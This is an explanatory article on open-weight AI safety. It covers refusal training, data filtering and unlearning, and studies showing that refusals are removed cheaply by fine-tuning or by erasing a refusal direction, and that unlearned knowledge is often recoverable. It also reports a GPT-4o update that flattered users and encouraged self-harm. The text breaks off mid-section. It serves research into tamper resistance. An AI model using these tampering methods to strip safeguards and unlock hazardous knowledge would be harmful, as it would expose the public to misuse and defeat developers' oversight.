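# From refusal training to capability removal in open-weight AI models

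## What is the difference between a model that refuses and a model that cannot?

Most developers of large language models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A model may fail to give a dangerous answer because it has the relevant knowledge but declines to share it, or because it lacks that knowledge. Users will rarely notice which is the case as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers. The difference starts to matter when the developer publishes the model, because anyone with a copy can retrain it, and it generally takes much less retraining to stop a model from declining than to teach it a subject it never learned.

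### Weights and training

A language model is an enormous collection of numbers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Engineers call these numbers weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The collection contains no list of facts that a developer could open and edit. When researchers say that a model "knows" some chemistry, they mean that the numbers combine to make correct sentences about chemistry more likely than wrong ones.

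Training usually runs in three phases. In pretraining, the longest, the model works through a huge, varied body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, continues with a smaller selection of better or more specialised text, such as code and mathematics. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It uses examples of instructions with good replies, reinforcement learning (which rewards better answers), and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, report that each phase is smaller than the one before, and that post-training is often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained fairly small research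 models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing text.

A model gains its knowledge of the world during pretraining, and post-training mostly adapts it to tasks and people, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge has proved hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Refusal training is therefore applied to a model that has already learned from the pretraining text. Later training can add knowledge too. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes lengthy supplemental training on advanced technical concepts after pretraining, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model also has to check what it is taught in later phases.

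Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters so that the model writes in the house style. Fine-tuning works the same way as earlier training but is shorter, and refusal training is one kind of fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights, some examples and enough computing power, not only the developer, can fine-tune the model again with other aims.

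### What changes when the weights are public

Users reach a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). The developer can see what they ask, close the accounts of those who misuse the model, block dangerous questions and answers with separate filters, and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and alter. (It may not be "open-source", a term some people reserve for models whose developers also disclose enough code and information for outsiders to study how they were made.) Once someone has downloaded the file, the developer's controls no longer work, and that person can run the model without the filters.

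When a developer releases a model's weights, the ability to recall the model is probably the hardest loss to make up for. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, but it could not recall the copies people already had.

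An open-weight release typically goes through several stages, and the developer has fewer options at each one. Before training, the developer chooses the model's size and training text. It then trains and tests the model, and often offers it as a service for a time before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began serving Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, says it released GLM-5.3 more gradually. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access through the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026),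 which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

While a model is still closed, the developer can watch how people use it, change plans, and open it at any time. After publication, other companies host the model on their own machines, and other people fine-tune it, compress it or merge it with other models and publish the results, so the developer can never close it again.

People who lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards can still use a version that someone else has altered. Tse and colleagues sort possible users into four tiers: ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. They point out that the tiers interact, because one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the altered version for ordinary users to download. A safeguard therefore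 has to hold against the most capable people who care to attack it, and if it fails once, it has in effect failed for everybody. Size gives the largest models some protection, since they need expensive hardware to run at all, let alone to fine-tune. But that limits who can use the model for any purpose, and it does not depend on the safeguards.

### One question, four models

Suppose a user asks four models how to carry out a laboratory procedure that the law restricts to licensed laboratories. None gives a usable answer, but the reasons differ, and so does what a person with the weights would have to do to get one.

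One kind of model knows the procedure but refuses to explain it. Its pretraining text included papers on the procedure, and refusal training later taught it to decline without removing that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 remark by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" around what a model can already do. A person who wants the answer only has to remove the refusal, which researchers have repeatedly found takes few resources.

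An unlearned model began in the same way, but its developer then trained it further to erase the subject. The unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text and holds them steady on ordinary text. Li and colleagues' unlearned model produced gibberish where the original model would have refused or answered. Researchers disagree about whether the knowledge is really gone. Tse and colleagues judge that unlearning techniques have obscured hazardous knowledge rather than removed it. If they are right, an attacker's task is to recover it.

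A filtered model was never trained on the procedure, because its developer deleted the relevant documents from the training data. An attacker therefore has nothing to recover, and would have to collect the missing literature and find enough computing power to train the model on it. That makes the filtered model the best candidate for one that "cannot", but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions on the forbidden subject when the prompt included a text containing the answer.

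Finally, a tamper-resistant model has learned the procedure but refuses to describe it, and its developer has trained it so that the refusal is hard to undo. Tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal signals after release, through fine-tuning or more direct editing. Researchers measure resistance by the effort an attack takes, counted in training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights), examples or tokens. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the developer can only hope to make tampering laborious.

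Unlearning and filtering are both forms of capability removal, since both aim to leave the model unable to help. Developers can combine approaches, for example by filtering a model's training data and also training it to refuse. Researchers can measure tamper resistance in any model. In a filtered model, it is how long the model takes to learn what its developer filtered out.

### Refusal rates and capability scores

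*Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will share it, and developers test the two separately. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A capability score is the share of tasks or questions in a field that it gets right. A model can score very high on both. Grok 4.6, a closed model, refused 100.0% of the dangerous biology requests in one of xAI's internal tests, and it also correctly answered 90.0% of the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. xAI ran the knowledge test with its production safeguards off, because they would otherwise mask what the model can do. If xAI published the weights, the refusal rate would be reliable only until somebody altered the model, but the hazardous knowledge would still be available.

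Both figures can also be low. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their research models as assistants, so nobody had taught the filtered ones to refuse requests. Those models would presumably do badly on a refusal test, but they would also have little harmful knowledge to reveal.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the usual public benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Published by Li and colleagues, it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are meant to be harmless. They cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and Li and colleagues removed whatever their experts flagged as sensitive. To check whether results on the harmless questions track results on the dangerous ones, they kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. In each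 case, accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This is encouraging, though two models and one unlearning method are a small sample.

Each question has four possible answers. In the procedure of Li and colleagues nobody reads a written reply. The tester looks at which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable and counts that as its answer, so there is no opportunity to refuse. A model that knows nothing will be right about 25% of the time, and it is the distance above 25% that carries information. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

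*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and therefore *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

On this simple assumption a score of 50% corresponds to knowing a third of the answers, and 90% to knowing about 87% of them.

The assumption overstates the models' knowledge, since not all guessing is blind. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer in the biology part would score 46%, which the formula would convert to knowledge of 28% of the material. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could get right from the answers alone, and kept 868. With that many questions, luck can move a pure guesser's score by about three percentage points in either direction, so 25% and 27% are not meaningfully different. They also used a second format, with 1,076 questions, in which the tester never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each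 answer separately, which leaves less room for guessing by elimination.

A low WMDP score supports a stronger conclusion than a high one. Li and colleagues regard a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score to show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps. WMDP also does not test laboratory skill or tool use. Leading models now score around 90% in biology, so the benchmark is no longer much help in ranking them. It is more useful at the low end of the scale, for checking whether a developer's attempt to remove knowledge has worked.

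Even there, it cannot distinguish all four models. The plain refusing model and the tamper-resistant one will both refuse and both score well. The unlearned model and the filtered one will both score near 25% if the unlearning and filtering worked. Distinguishing them requires tampering with each model and measuring it again. In a malicious fine-tuning test, a developer does this to its own model before release, training it to be as dangerous as possible and recording the result. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of no other leading open-weight model with a reported pre-release test of this kind.

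### From refusal to removal

In 2023, when Meta's Llama helped make open-weight language models popular, developers relied mainly on refusal training. Li and colleagues still called it the primary safeguard in 2024. They doubted that filtering would do much better, because an attacker could restore the missing information by fine-tuning, and they recommended unlearning mainly to companies that keep their weights private. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were by then less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the information they contained had come to matter more. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that the burden of protecting open-weight models moves back to pretraining, and they advised developers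 to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from its weights. They also warned against relying on filtering alone. The objection from 2024 remains, but people now treat it as a question of how much work the attacker must do.

Each alternative has drawbacks. Unlearning removes some useful abilities along with harmful ones, and in computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filtering mistake may be discovered only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may require starting again. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a dangerous task with the model than with other available means, and on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models already allow. Known harm from text models without safeguards appears to be small so far, although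 abusers have widely used altered image models. If little harm has followed from safeguards that anyone can remove, the benefits of the alternatives may not justify their drawbacks.

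## How easily are refusals removed, and why?

Researchers have removed most of a model's refusals with as few as ten training examples, or for a few dollars, often without making the model noticeably less capable. The first experiments date from 2023. Later experiments cover more models and show more varied results, but removal worked on every model in the largest comparison so far.

### The first experiments

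In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on harmful requests paired with obliging answers. They tested the model before and after on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, was 0.3% before fine-tuning. It rose to 50% with ten training examples and 80% with fifty, and a hundred raised it no further. The run with ten examples took five training steps, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples to teach a model to refuse.

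They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private, through the API that OpenAI offered to customers. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop it. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has some of the same problems as one that publishes weights, although it can improve its screening or close the service.

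*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) tested whether refusals could be removed from a model much larger than 7 billion weights without making it less capable. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2, at the time the most capable open-weight model, on a single graphics processor for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of common-sense sentence completion. Lermen and colleagues published neither the altered model nor their training data.

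A method published the following year removes refusals without any training, so it needs no harmful answers to train on. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction in this space on which refusal depended. Erasing it mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Permanently erasing the direction from a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 in computing.

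General ability hardly suffered. In the largest model of each family, the MMLU score changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a cautious model does better. But refusals did not disappear equally in all conditions. In one test, the altered Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests when given Meta's default instructions, compared with 62.9% without them. Whoever runs the model supplies those instructions, so they offer no protection against someone who leaves them out.

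*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they correspond to distinct directions, so the single-direction account is too simple. Strengthening or weakening any of these directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses, but some components of refusal remain after an edit, which may help explain why the method works better on some models than on others.

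### The evidence in 2026

*Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026), a University of Waterloo press release from August, announced that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 popular open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tried nine attacks on each model, with up to 40 settings per attack. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Within that limit, the most effective attack raised the harmfulness scores of all 21 models above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

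The limit on lost ability matters because a careless attack can ruin a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and maximised only harmfulness, Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Such a model will answer any request, but its answers are unlikely to be useful. An attacker therefore has to search for good settings, though the search need not be long, since the various malicious attacks averaged 0.82 to 0.85 on the ordinary 7- and 8-billion-weight models.

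The press release makes the result sound broader than it is. All 21 models are small, with at most 8 billion weights. Some are base models, which have not gone through post-training and so had few refusals to lose, and five are versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had tried to harden. Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter test on two larger models, using 64 harmful examples. Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, each higher than its 8-billion-weight relative under the same kind of attack, so their size did not protect them. A far larger model such as Kimi K3 would cost more to alter, but mainly because of the hardware it needs.

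Results vary more between models than the headline suggests. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) removed refusals from six models in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and the other was editing the weights directly, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Three of the six are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the share of 323 harmful requests that each model refused and the average drop in score on seven tests of general ability.

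| Model | Refused before | Refused after fine-tuning | Refused after direct edit | Ability lost, fine-tuning | Ability lost, direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning) | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B (reasoning) | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
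| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B (reasoning) | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

No model lost all its refusals, and one reasoning model kept most of them after the direct edit. Fine-tuning also made the models invent facts more often. These figures probably understate what a persistent attacker could do, because Halloran used one standard recipe for each method rather than searching for the best settings for each model, as Hossain and colleagues did.

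Some newer models resist a limited attempt to remove their refusals better than their predecessors do, but there is no general trend, and a model that resists one method may not resist another. In November 2026, Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, studied "abliteration", which removes refusals by editing weights without further training. He compared five pairs of older and newer models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B with their predecessors, and allowed the same limited effort for each model. After edits of the kind Arditi and colleagues introduced, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point fewer and 37 points more of 972 harmful requests than the older one. After a more recent kind of edit, the difference ranged from 26 points fewer to 34 points more.

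### Why so little training is enough

A handful of examples is enough to remove refusals that took a great many examples to train. One explanation is that the training never changed the model very much. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small artificial models so that they could know exactly what a model had learned. In one experiment, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the training strings, the count of the new letter was always the count of the old one plus a fixed number, *q*. The model could learn to count the new letter, but it could also get every training example right by counting the old letter and adding *q*.

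Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically produces the second kind of solution. The old ability stays intact, and the model learns a small transformation on top of it, which they call a "wrapper". If the original ability is a function *f*, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is the wrapper. In the example, *g* just adds *q*. Two further results support this. When the researchers deleted a few weights or neurons, the model went back to its old task. And when they fine-tuned it on a little of the original data, the old behaviour returned after a few steps, far faster than a model would learn it from scratch.

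Refusal would fit this pattern if the wrapper were something like "when the request looks harmful, decline". Removing it would be quick, because the model would not have to relearn the chemistry or the programming. This extrapolates from toy models, whose results Jain and colleagues backed up with one experiment on a small model trained on children's stories, but the results on large models agree with it. If refusal training had damaged the underlying knowledge, Lermen and colleagues could not have restored fluent, specific answers with so little training.

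A second explanation concerns where in an answer the safety training acts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base versions. They went through a set of harmful answers token by token and measured how far the two versions disagreed about what should come next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

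*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)],

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the probability that the base model gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is zero when the two models agree completely. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, a Google model, it was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller after that. Safety training had mostly taught the models how to begin.

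The opening words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful, because a language model continues whatever text it has so far. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the answer already opened with an apology and "I cannot". The safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers by default, but did so more than half the time when the answer had already begun by complying.

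Fine-tuning only has to change the first few words of a model's answers to remove refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples and found that the opening tokens changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also suggest why developers end up with such shallow training. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it produces itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. Developers can make the training deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method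 between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. That helps against users who try to trick a model past its opening words. It is less clear whether it helps much against someone who can retrain the whole model.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

If refusal is a thin layer, training unrelated to safety might damage it by accident. Jain and colleagues predicted this, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues observed it when they fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of worst-grade answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, had a somewhat smaller effect. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

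Newer models have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), after standard fine-tuning on medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 33% to 38% of requests in three safety tests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly also made Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights substantially more harmful, though still far less harmful than deliberately attacked models.

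A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own letters may thus weaken the model's refusals without noticing, because nothing in its daily work would reveal the change. If the hospital then publishes the adapted model, other users get the weakened refusals too. The developer's refusal rate applies to the original model and may already be wrong for versions that nobody meant to make less safe.

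### What a refusal rate says about a downloadable model

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a simple way to put the argument into numbers. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

*E* = *a* × *c*,

where *a* is its accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and *c* is the share of dangerous requests with which it complies. Suppose model A scores 90% on WMDP and refuses 99% of dangerous requests, while model B scores 30%, barely better than guessing, and refuses half. Then *E* is 0.009 for A and 0.15 for B, so B looks about seventeen times as dangerous. Now somebody removes the refusals from both. If that costs no ability, *c* rises to 1 and *E* becomes equal to *a*: 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. The order has reversed, and the original refusal rates no longer appear in the result.

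Dombrowski and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights. One of their methods for removing refusals was fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The difference in *E* before and after removal grew with model size, because larger models know more. A test that leaves refusals in place will therefore understate the danger most for the most capable models. OpenAI accepted this implication when it judged its open-weight model gpt-oss by a deliberately altered version, described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

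Halloran's figures show that removal is sometimes incomplete and has noticeable drawbacks, contrary to what the argument assumes. But they do not make the refusal rate a reliable measure of how a model will behave after tampering. Before tampering, his six models refused between 39% and 99% of harmful requests. After tampering with whichever of the two methods worked better on each model, they refused between 10% and 35%, and the models that refused most before were not the ones that refused most afterward. Llama 3.1 8B went from 98.4% to 9.9%, while one of the reasoning models went from 39.3% to 26.5%. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, though.

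Many users never alter a model, so the original refusal rate fairly describes what they will encounter. That rate differs between developers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 unaltered open-weight models (a different set from that of Hossain and colleagues). Llama models suppressed more harmful answers but also refused more harmless requests, while DeepSeek and Qwen models were more permissive in both respects. These tendencies stayed much the same across sizes and generations within a family, which suggests that they reflect what each developer wanted. A refusal that a skilled attacker could get past in less than an afternoon may well stop a person who asks for something harmful on impulse, or a child using a homework program.

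That protection has weakened because casual users can now download models that someone else has altered. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, many of them suitable for home computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until software that automates the work came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier count with a different method, found 11,598 such models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Download counts don't show how many people use the models, and a few very popular models pull up the average. Even so, an ordinary user who wants a model that does not refuse only has to pick a different file, so refusals in the unaltered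 model mainly restrain people who don't look for an altered one.

Refusals matter more when a company runs the model on its own servers, because its customers cannot alter the weights. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that open-weight models hosted in the cloud may be an exception to the general lack of monitoring. A refusal rate is informative for such a service unless the company itself offers an altered model, as some do. However, the same rate may not apply to the downloaded model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, treats refusals by the API separately from refusals by the model. A filter on the server is not part of the download, so a person who downloads the weights does not have to remove the refusals it produced.

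## Can dangerous knowledge be erased after training?

Unlearning can lower a model's score on a dangerous subject almost to the level of guessing while preserving most of its other abilities. But researchers found most of the knowledge still in the weights, and further training on a few examples often restored it. Two more thorough approaches have done much better in small experiments. One repeats a large part of the model's training, and the other works only if the developer plans for it before training begins.

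### How unlearning works

A model contains no list of facts to edit, so unlearning works through examples. The developer collects a forget set of text on the subject the model should lose, and a retain set of text on things it should keep. Further training then adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse on the forget set and stays as it was on the retain set. The most direct method, gradient difference, trains as usual on the retain set but reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the actual next token less probable.

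Later papers usually compare their methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. RMU acts on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process text. For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers behind WMDP's questions, but not the questions themselves. The retain set was Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers for it, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because training on text close to the forbidden subject partly restored the model's knowledge of that subject.

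The training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. RMU's loss has two terms:

*L*(forget) = average over forget-set tokens *t* of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

*L*(retain) = average over retain-set tokens *t* of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²

*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain)

Here *M*(*t*) is the activation of the model in training at token *t* and one chosen layer, and *M*₀(*t*) is the activation of an unmodified copy of the original model at the same place. The vector **u** is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The number *c* sets how far along **u** the activations should go, and *α* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance.

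When the model reads a passage from a virology paper, the first term stays large until the activations have moved to *c***u**, a point unrelated to virology. The later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless signal whatever the passage was about, and cannot turn it into a sensible answer. When the model reads about a football club, the second term penalises any departure from what the original model would have done. For Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues applied the loss at the seventh layer, set *c* to 6.5 and *α* to 1,200, and changed weights in only three layers. An earlier version of the method pushed the activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. They switched to a random direction after finding that only the size of the activations mattered.

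The published results looked very good. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr. These left its biology score between 44% and 60% and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

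A loss of one or two points on MMLU understates the damage, since MMLU covers 57 subjects and most of them have little to do with biology. RMU also removed much of Zephyr's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues had the model unlearn international and professional law, and its accuracy in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. A model with broad damage to its knowledge of biology would score low on WMDP too, so a low score is weak evidence of precise erasure, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also warns.

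Circuit breaking, a close relative of RMU, comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It keeps the retain term but changes the forget term. RMU sends all harmful text to one fixed point, whereas circuit breaking only requires that the new activations be at right angles to the original ones. Its forget term is

max(0, cos[*M*(*t*), *M*₀(*t*)]),

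where the cosine is 1 if the two activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. That leaves no random vector to choose and no *c* to tune. Zou and colleagues also had a different purpose. They trained on harmful replies instead of documents about a subject, because they wanted to interrupt a model that had begun to write such a reply, whatever trick had got it started. In Llama 3 8B, the rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten conditions, nine of which were attacks. Scores for conversation hardly changed. None of the nine attacks retrained the model, however. (O'Brien and colleagues later used circuit breaking on top of data filtering.)

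### Erased or hidden?

Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU erases knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi 34B answer two dangerous questions. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced only gibberish. However, fine-tuning an unlearned model on the computer-security forget set restored its score.

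That last result is ambiguous because the forget set contains the knowledge in question, and the model may have learned it again from there. To find out whether the knowledge had remained in the model, a tester has to retrain it on data that does not contain the answers.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released. They measured the original model at 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions and the unlearned one at 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten examples from a retain set that did not overlap with the forget set raised the unlearned model's score to 61.6% and left its MMLU score almost unchanged. With a thousand such examples, the biology score recovered completely. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set instead raised it to 62.4%.

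A convenient way to express such results is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

*r* = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning).

Here *r* is the fraction of the points lost to unlearning that retraining restored, from zero for none to one for all. Unlearning lowered the model's score by 64.4 − 29.9 = 34.5 points. Retraining on the five forget-set examples restored 62.4 − 29.9 = 32.5 of them, so *r* = 32.5/34.5, or about 94%. For the ten harmless examples, *r* = 31.7/34.5, or about 92%.

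Łucki and colleagues also trained a copy of Zephyr in the ordinary way to refuse questions on the same subjects. After training on five forget-set examples, that model regained about 81% of its lost accuracy, so the unlearned model was if anything easier to restore than one trained to refuse. A model unlearned with another method, negative preference optimisation, regained less, 51%, but the unlearning had already lowered its MMLU score by six points. Five examples is also a very small attack, and training on ten harmless examples restored about two thirds of what negative preference optimisation had removed.

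Łucki and colleagues could also restore the RMU model without retraining it. They compared it with the original model to find the direction in which RMU had shifted each layer's activations, then cancelled the shift while the model was running. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. This fits the account in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, that RMU floods the model's internal signals with junk whenever hazardous text appears, and that clearing out the junk recovers much of the knowledge. Some of the knowledge stayed inaccessible, so the post concludes that RMU also has a deeper effect. Łucki and colleagues recovered more by treating each layer separately, which suggests that even this deeper effect mostly hid the knowledge rather than erasing it.

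A stricter test comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They begin with a definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *θ* the weights after the original training and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

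*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, somebody who studied the unlearned weights as closely as possible would have no better chance of naming the right year than somebody who had never seen them.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect independent facts, such as the years of events in the twentieth century, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. Since learning the date of one event does not help with the date of another, the model must have kept the 157 dates if its accuracy on them rises.

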